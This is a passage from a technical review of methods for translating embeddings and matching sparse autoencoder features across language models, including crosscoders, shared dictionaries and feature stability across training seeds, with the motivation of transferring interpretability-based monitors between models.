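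Small networks convert each model's embeddings to a shared space and back. If F₁ translates from the first model to the second and F₂ translates back, the training signal has four parts:

- An adversarial loss trains other networks, the discriminators, to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to fool them. It does the same in the shared space.
- A reconstruction loss requires an embedding to survive conversion to the shared space and back.
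- A cycle loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², requires it to survive translation to the other model and back.
- A geometry loss requires translation to preserve the inner products between embeddings.

Even all four together cannot always identify the right translation. Suppose the receiving model's cloud of embeddings looked the same after a quarter turn. Adding a quarter turn to a correct translation would still produce a realistic cloud and preserve every inner product, and the reverse map could undo it, but inputs would receive the wrong embeddings. The method therefore depends on the cloud being irregular enough that translated embeddings can match it in only one way.

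Jha and colleagues counted how often the correct embedding, among 8,192 candidates, was closest to the translation, and for ordinary text it often was. They trained on questions and Wikipedia answers and also tested on medical records.

| Translation | Wikipedia: cosine similarity | Wikipedia: correct match | Medical: cosine similarity | Medical: correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% |
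| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 0.86 | 54% |

When Jha and colleagues translated GTR embeddings into E5's space, the results were about as similar to E5's own embeddings for medical text as for Wikipedia, but they no longer distinguished one medical record from another. In a disease lookup using the translated embeddings, at least one of the ten best guesses was correct for 9% of records, compared with at least 88% using either model's own embeddings. Translated embeddings usually did about as well as the models' own at identifying the topics of tweets.

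GTE and E5 both derive from BERT, and their embeddings are so compatible that comparing them without translation matched 98% of the medical records correctly. Translating them with vec2vec lowered this accuracy.

Training was also unreliable. Of 15 training runs with different random seeds, 14 reached 80% correct matches for two related models, but only 3 did so for unrelated ones. The main results use the best of several runs. Correct matches fell from 92% to 1% when training used 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million. Translation from GTE to CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, almost never found the correct match.

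Later methods use simpler maps. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) matches clusters between the two spaces, then fits a linear map. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* to align pictures with text. They repeatedly divide each space into 30 clusters and pair the cluster centres to maximise linear CKA, which gives rough guesses about which picture belongs with which caption. They then fit an orthogonal map to the guesses, use the map to make better guesses, and repeat.

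With the new method, 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the true match on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 22.3% for *mini-vec2vec*, and vec2vec was generally close to guessing. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, it was 0.06%. Among 5,000 captions, about 770 would rank ahead of the right one with the new method and 3 with CLIP. The map still identified the subject of a CIFAR-10 picture 47% of the time, against 10% by chance. Schnaus and colleagues say it recovers coarse structure, and they found that CKA predicts which models it will work for. Adding up to 100 pairs improved the alignment considerably.

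### Agreeing on an interface before training

*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes fixing the shared coordinates before any network is trained. A protocol specifies the point in the computation at which networks exchange a vector, what the vector must encode, and what a receiving network must be able to do with it. Each developer then trains a network to meet the protocol, without access to the other networks.

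In one test, eight tiny transformers learned to look up the value paired with a key, passing the information through a vector of four numbers. Four of the transformers learned only the task, while the other four also learned to make the vector encode a shared target. All eight solved the task perfectly. When a network received another's vector in place of its own, accuracy was 100% for those trained with the shared target and 36% for those trained without it.

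A receiving network can also compute results that the sender did not have enough input to compute. In another task, the sender computed an intermediate result, and only the receiver saw the further input needed for the answer. The exchange kept about 84% of the receiver's normal advantage over a corrupted input.

The method requires labels for what the vector should encode, in addition to those for the task, and it works with existing networks only after retraining. Exchanging vectors between networks can also reduce performance. In a test with CIFAR-100 images, ConvNeXt networks scored 0.48 on a normalized measure of accuracy with their own vectors and 0.36 with vectors from ResNets, although the ResNets did better with ConvNeXt vectors than with their own.

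Meeting the stated requirements does not guarantee that a vector will work, either. When Bagheri randomized the parts of the vectors that the protocol's own readout ignores, the readout hardly changed, but the receiving networks' error tripled.

Whoever designs the protocol also has to know in advance which distinctions will matter. In one experiment, every input had four independent properties, each with four possible values, and the protocol covered only three of the properties. Receiving networks identified those three correctly 95% of the time but the fourth only 26% of the time, which is about chance. Each network's own activations still encoded all four properties almost perfectly, so a probe for the fourth could have worked on the network it came from and failed on the others.

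## Matching sparse dictionary features across language models

Stitching layers and shared coordinates translate an activation as a whole. Researchers can also split each activation into parts, match the parts across networks, and translate a specification one part at a time. The parts usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

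### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of one layer of a frozen network. Its encoder turns an activation x into F numbers, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds x from those numbers:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The encoder vector eᵢ determines when feature i is active. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. F is usually many times the number of dimensions in x. A common training loss is

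$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the k largest values for each input.

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional layer has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

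The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, while an SAE feature ideally responds to one. A person can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

This makes features appealing units for translation. Suppose an alarm sounds when feature 412 of the source network exceeds 3. To transfer the alarm, one finds the corresponding feature in the receiving network, perhaps number 9,031, and rescales the threshold. If feature 412 is active on requests for weapons and feature 9,031 on recipes, the match is obviously wrong, whereas errors in a stitching matrix are much harder to spot. But matching features is itself a substantial problem, because their order in a dictionary is arbitrary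 and some may have no counterpart.

### Matching by correlation

The usual method is to run both networks on the same text and record how strongly every feature responds to every token. If uᵢ lists the responses of source feature i and vⱼ those of receiving feature j, the best partner of i is the feature j that gives the highest correlation:

$$\rho_i^{A\to B} = \max_j \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(u_i-\bar u_i)(v_j-\bar v_j)\big]}{\sigma(u_i)\,\sigma(v_j)},$$

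where the bars denote averages and σ the standard deviation. Correlation ignores differences in scale, which is why a threshold needs rescaling after the match. The method also needs tokens that line up, so the two networks normally have to split text in the same way.

Best partners need not be mutual or one-to-one. Suppose a text has eight tokens. In network A, a dog feature is active on tokens 1 to 3, a cat feature on token 4, and a plant feature on tokens 5 and 6. Network B has one pet feature, active on tokens 1 to 4, and its own plant feature. Every active feature has the value 1.

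| Feature in A | Correlation with "pet" in B | Correlation with "plant" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.77 | −0.45 |
| Cat | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Plant | −0.58 | 1.00 |

The "dog" and "cat" features both have "pet" as their best match, but the best match for "pet" is "dog". If someone moved an alarm for cats to the "pet" feature, it would go off correctly on token 4 and falsely on tokens 1 to 3.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) instead forces a one-to-one match by reordering one dictionary to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. It applies this to different layers of one model, where the residual stream provides common coordinates. Comparing weights directly would mean little for separately trained models, which have no common coordinates. A forced match also cannot supply a feature that one dictionary lacks. In the example, "cat" would have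 to be left unmatched or paired with a feature that means something else.

### Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared two small language models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, and Mamba-130M is a state-space model, which carries a running state forward much as RWKV does. Both learned from the same text and used the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block, which gave 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran one million tokens of web text through both models and looked for the Mamba feature that correlated most strongly with each Pythia feature.

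To interpret the result, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different random seed and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| Where they looked for partners | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

The average correlation for Mamba is 0.26 short of perfect. Most of that gap, 0.19, appears even when the language model stays the same and only the SAE training changes. A different training run accounts for another 0.05 and the change of architecture for 0.02, though the search for matches in Mamba covered twice as many dictionaries. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead of features, the correlations were close to zero.

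Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth in the two models. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

Correlations for individual features varied widely around the average. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that these were mostly very simple features that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in such a pair might respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning. A monitor for deception or harmful intent would probably depend on complex features, which match less closely than average.

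### Comparing the geometry of matched features

Correlation compares when features are active, not how their directions are arranged. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired features by correlation, then tested whether the decoder vectors of the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. If they are, a map fitted to some matched features might also transfer other features and steering directions between the models.

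Three filters came between the pairing and the comparison:

- They removed pairs whose strongest tokens were spaces, punctuation, line breaks or end-of-text markers.
- They kept only pairs with at least one keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most.
- They removed cases in which several features had the same partner.

About 20% of the pairs typically remained. Lan and colleagues then computed SVCCA, which allows for linear maps, and a stricter score called representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between features in one model with those in the other. As a baseline, they paired the same features at random.

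The middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. A linear map therefore roughly relates the two sets of directions, but it changes many of the distances between directions.

Groups of features for a single concept gave similar results (see the SVCCA scores in the next table). The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and the Gemma columns compare layer 12 of Gemma-1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2 2B.

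| Concept | Pythia: features | Matched | Shuffled | Gemma: features | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The baseline rises as groups get smaller, and for countries in the Gemma models the matched score was not significantly above it (p = 0.07).

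These scores describe only the features that match well. The keyword filter selects pairs that already look alike, and removing the pairs for spaces and punctuation raised the scores considerably. The comparison with random pairings shows that the matches matter, but it does not correct for this selection. The samples were also small, with 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature active once in 10,000 tokens would appear about twice in such a sample, too rarely for a reliable correlation. However, Lan and colleagues report that varying the text and the number of tokens did not drastically change their results.

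High correlation did not guarantee similar geometry. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

### One dictionary for two models

Training one dictionary on several models at once avoids the need to match features afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which gives each feature one activation but a separate direction for each model. If aᵐ(x) is the activation of model m, then

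$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\,a^m(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^m(x) = W^m_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + c^m.$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all the models, plus a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors:

$$\sum_m \lVert a^m(x)-\hat a^m(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert.$$

If a feature helps reconstruct only one model's activations, the penalty should shrink its decoder vector for the other model towards zero. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors should then show which features the models share.

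Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand appeared to belong only to the base model, a similar number only to the fine-tuned model, and the rest to both. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

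A shared crosscoder activation is weaker evidence that two models have the same feature than matching activations computed separately for each model. The crosscoder computes a single value from both models' activations, so a feature cannot be active in one model and inactive in the other, even if separate computations would differ.

### Features that only seem new

Conversely, a feature that seems to exist in only one model may be present in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced two such artefacts to the L1 penalty.

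They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has activation 1 whenever it occurs and contributes a vector of length s to the base model. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length n in the same direction, the base model's share of the loss is (s − n)² + λn. This is lowest when n is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of length 1 in the chat model gets a decoder vector of length 0.8, while a contribution of length 0.15 in the base model gets none. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

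The second artefact is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has a vector for each model, or with two features, one for each model. If the features are active on the same inputs, the penalty is the same in both cases:

$$f\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert.$$

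The loss therefore does not favor the shared feature. More generally, a combination of other features may already reconstruct the concept in the base model.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues multiply a supposedly chat-only feature's contribution by a number β and find the β that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it. The cause is shrinkage if the feature helps to explain what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, and decoupling if it overlaps with what other features have already reconstructed.

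In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the usual method identified 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes small decoder vectors to zero, and using two features for one concept counts twice toward the limit. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only features passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several different reasons to refuse a request.

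Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat-only features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by decoder vector length failed to pick out the important ones, but ranking them by the new test worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

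Even the complete dictionaries missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the part they did reconstruct. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Features exclusive to one model can also be hard to name. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active more often than shared features and to respond to several unrelated things.

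### SharedSAE

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a common dictionary for the two is relatively easy to find. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one for four models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another uses "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues therefore extended each model's span of tokens until all four spans covered the same characters, and used the activation at the last token of each span.

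Each model has its own encoder and decoder around a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time. During training, the method usually chooses those 128 by scaling the four encoders' outputs to equal length and adding them up. Half the time, a single randomly chosen model makes the choice for all four, so that the dictionary will later work with only one model running. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss for N models is

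$$\frac1N\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'} E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'}),$$

where E is the squared error relative to the squared length of the activation. The second sum requires the features computed from one model to reconstruct every other model's activations too.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE on each model. Ognev and colleagues then selected features for each model separately and measured how well the values of the same feature agreed between models.

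| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Shared dictionary, different models | 0.785 |
| Best partners from separate SAEs, different models | 0.45 |
| Best partners from two SAEs on the same model | 0.77 |

Matching separate dictionaries worked much less well here than it did for Pythia and Mamba. Those two models were trained on the same text, tokenized the same way, and their features could be matched across any layers. Ognev and colleagues compared models with different training data and used only one layer from each. The two studies also trained their SAEs differently and report different averages, so the comparison is rough, but the 0.74 reported for Pythia and Mamba is probably too optimistic for models from different developers.

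The shared dictionary's higher agreement comes partly from its training objective. In earlier, shorter runs, removing the second sum lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Those runs still selected features jointly across the models, so even the remaining agreement did not arise independently. Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to the finished dictionary by training only an encoder and decoder for each. When they left out each of the four models in turn and then added it this way, the average correlation was again 0.785.

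### A single dictionary on a common space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, separate aligning the models from learning sparse features. They first train a common 3,072-dimensional space, with linear maps into and out of it for each model and small nonlinear networks shared by all the models. The training objective rewards using each model's activations to reconstruct both its own activations and those of the other models, and mapping the same text to the same part of the space. They then fix the space and train one ordinary TopK SAE on it, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. The SAE receives no label identifying which model an activation came from.

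The source models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. To compare two of them on the same text, Kim and colleagues took the set of active features for each and computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(S_1,S_2) = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}.$$

The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means that two sets of 32 features share 24. OLMo-2-7B had the same level of overlap with the other models, although it was added after the common space was complete and was not used to train the SAE.

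The common space already places the same text at nearly the same point for every model, so a dictionary trained on it should give similar features across models. The overlap shows that the conversion into the space is accurate enough to produce this similarity, but not that separate SAEs would have found the same features.

Kim and colleagues also chose models that were likely to fit. They first tested whether a linear map from each candidate to Llama could identify the matching text among 4,096 options. The models they kept succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. They excluded Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, whose success rates never exceeded 4.7%. Failing this test may not rule out a shared dictionary, since SharedSAE included the smaller Gemma-3-1B.

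The shared dictionary made the models' predictions somewhat worse. When Kim and colleagues replaced Qwen3's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions, Qwen3's prediction loss rose by 0.349 nats, compared with 0.061 for an SAE trained on Qwen3 alone. They report that the shared SAE retains 95.7% of the separate SAE's usefulness, but they measure usefulness relative to replacing the activations with zeros. That replacement raises the loss by 6.794 nats, so almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well.

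### Co-activation, meaning and causal role

Correlation and Jaccard overlap measure whether two features are active on the same inputs. Two features can be very highly correlated and still differ on inputs that are important for monitoring. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and its partner is active on 990 of these and nowhere else. If both features have a value of 1 whenever they are active, their correlation is 0.995. But the ten tokens the partner misses could all come from an unusual kind of attack that a monitor was meant to catch.

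Similar meaning is a stronger claim, because a description should also apply to inputs outside the sample. Ognev and colleagues used an automated system to write one description of each shared feature and score, from 0 to 1, how clearly it fitted the feature's activity in each model. About 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four. The good descriptions therefore transferred well, but most features did not get one. Automatic labelling was no better for separate SAEs, where 4% to 10% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9.

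Features with the same meaning can also affect their models' behaviour differently. Ognev and colleagues found that clarity scores for the same feature correlated at more than 0.9 between models. Faithfulness scores, which concern the feature's effect on the model's behaviour, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, and another measure of how features influence the output correlated at 0.48. They conclude that the models use the shared features in partly different ways.

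Wang and colleagues found a related difference between Pythia and Mamba. Both models can continue a repeated sequence, predicting B after "A B … A". By replacing parts of Mamba's computation and observing how the prediction changed, they showed that Mamba uses much the same algorithm as a transformer. However, Mamba writes information about B into its running state one token late, which transformers do not do.

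How closely features must match across models depends on whether they are used for monitoring or steering. A monitor only reads activations, so it can work if the matched feature is active on the right inputs, including those that occur in use. Steering also requires the feature to have the same effect in the receiving model. In SharedSAE, adding some of the shared features to the activations steered all four models towards the same concept. But features that only detect particular tokens never steered the output, so a feature can work as a detector in every model without being able to steer any of them.

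## Whether sparse features reappear when training is repeated

Matching features between two models is informative only if each dictionary depends mostly on its model. But SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary for the same layer. If 50% of the features in model A's dictionary have no partner in model B's, but 45% also have no partner in a second dictionary trained on model A, the missing matches are almost no evidence of a difference between the models. In the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, retraining the SAE accounted for most of the gap in correlation.

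### One layer, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. No map is needed in this case, because both dictionaries describe the same activation space. They counted shared features as follows:

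1. Find the one-to-one pairing that gives the encoder vectors the highest average cosine similarity.
2. Do the same for the decoder vectors.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained on Pythia. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

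Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and was active on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could have concluded that Pythia has no feature for these citations.

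ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across training runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima in the training loss.

They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched features across layers in this collection, so their success probably depended partly on the shared seed.

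### How often each feature reappears

Comparing two dictionaries cannot show whether a missing feature is usually missing or was just unlucky once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated the probability that each of its features would reappear:

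$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big].$$

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, and the sum counts the other SAEs that contain a similar vector. A feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 of the 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (four of the 95). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

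Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of deleting stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still reduced the variance explained and worsened GPT-2's predictions far more.

A likely reason is that leaving out a feature that contributes a lot to the reconstruction raises the training loss considerably whatever the starting weights, while many different sets of weak features may give about the same loss. Consistent with this, giving low-variance directions more weight in the loss reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three other sets of dictionaries, for GPT-2, Pythia and a small model trained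 on children's stories. The weakest features, which supplied about 10% of the total squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between seeds.

Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. This is somewhat reassuring for a monitor of harmful intent. However, a feature active on one token in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction, even if those are the tokens the monitor is meant to catch.

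A good description doesn't show that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared when training was repeated.

They confirmed the difference between ReLU and TopK and found that it comes with poorer reconstruction. JumpReLU, listed in the table, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

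| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

About 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after longer training, on ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had better results when they pooled features from several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable features.

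### Different axes in the same plane

A feature can fail to reappear even though both dictionaries cover the same part of activation space. Suppose some of a layer's activations lie in a plane, and each dictionary has three directions there, 120 degrees apart:

- Dictionary A has a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).
- Dictionary B has b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0) and b₃ = (0.5, −0.87).

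Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of each dictionary, so either dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features (k = 2). Which dictionary training finds therefore depends only on the starting weights. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in A and one in B is 0.5, so the dictionaries share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

| Activation | Active in A | Active in B |
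|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | a₁ = 2 | b₁ = 2, b₃ = 2 |
| (1, 1.73) | a₁ = 2, a₂ = 2 | b₁ = 2 |
| (−1, 1.73) | a₂ = 2 | b₁ = 2, b₂ = 2 |

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognisably similar across seeds.

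In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also approximated other SAEs' unstable features well. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Even random vectors would have around 60% of their squared length in a subspace that large. The researchers say their results support this mechanism but do not prove that it explains every unstable feature.

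Concepts that vary continuously, for example around a circle, might have a similar effect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that an SAE can represent such a concept either with a small group of features that span the whole curve or with many features that each cover a piece of it. Two SAEs could easily divide the same curve at different places.

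### Sparsity and crowding

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of k. They counted a feature as stable if both other SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

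At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, or never active. Among features active often enough to measure, about 16% were stable, so dead features explain only part of the drop. The layer has just 512 dimensions, and when a dictionary can use 256 directions at once, training does little to favor particular ones.

Lim and colleagues also looked for signs that a feature is stable without training several SAEs. The best single sign was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature is active. Combining six such statistics gave an AUROC of 0.87.

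Crowded features reappeared more often than less crowded ones. This was unexpected, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to choose the directions. The stable matches look genuine, rather than the result of some vector in a crowded region passing the threshold by chance. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations near zero. The greater stability of crowded features does not rule out the shared-subspace explanation for unstable features, but it fits poorly with the artificial data, where the features crowded into a plane were the unstable ones.

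### Similar performance without the same features

Two SAEs can perform about equally well even when their features largely differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule to count shared features. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK. The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions perfectly and 0 if it does no better than replacing the activations with zeros.

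| Training tokens | Average shortfall in prediction score | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 83% | 29% |

The prediction score is easy to do well on, as with Kim and colleagues' shared dictionary. But more data also brought little or no consistent benefit on several other tests, such as finding a single feature that detects a given concept.

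These percentages do not measure seed dependence directly, because the SAEs were trained on different amounts of data. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three published examples, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, the overlap between different seeds could be even lower.

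Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features under four conditions. The two SAEs must have the same objective, their average losses must approach the same long-run values, training must find the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, in any order. More data helps meet the second condition. But the plane example violates the fourth, and training that stops at a local optimum violates the third, so more data alone may not be enough to make the features match.

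### Why the reported shares differ

The percentages look inconsistent partly because the studies count different things.

| Dictionaries | Features | What counts as reappearing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other SAE | 30% |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other SAE | 42% |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Decoder match in one other SAE, on average | 75% |
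| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 91 of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
| Pythia-70m, k = 64 (Lim and colleagues) | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other SAEs | 64% |

The two GPT-2 figures describe the same dictionaries. A feature that reappears in 90% of training runs has a 90% chance of matching in one other SAE, an 81% chance of matching in two others, and only about a 3% chance of matching in at least 91 of 95.

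Dictionary size probably explains some of the remaining difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in another seed when the dictionary had 512 features, compared with 87% for 4,096 and 54% for 32,768, although k was also higher for the largest dictionary. In some layers, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable features in larger dictionaries.

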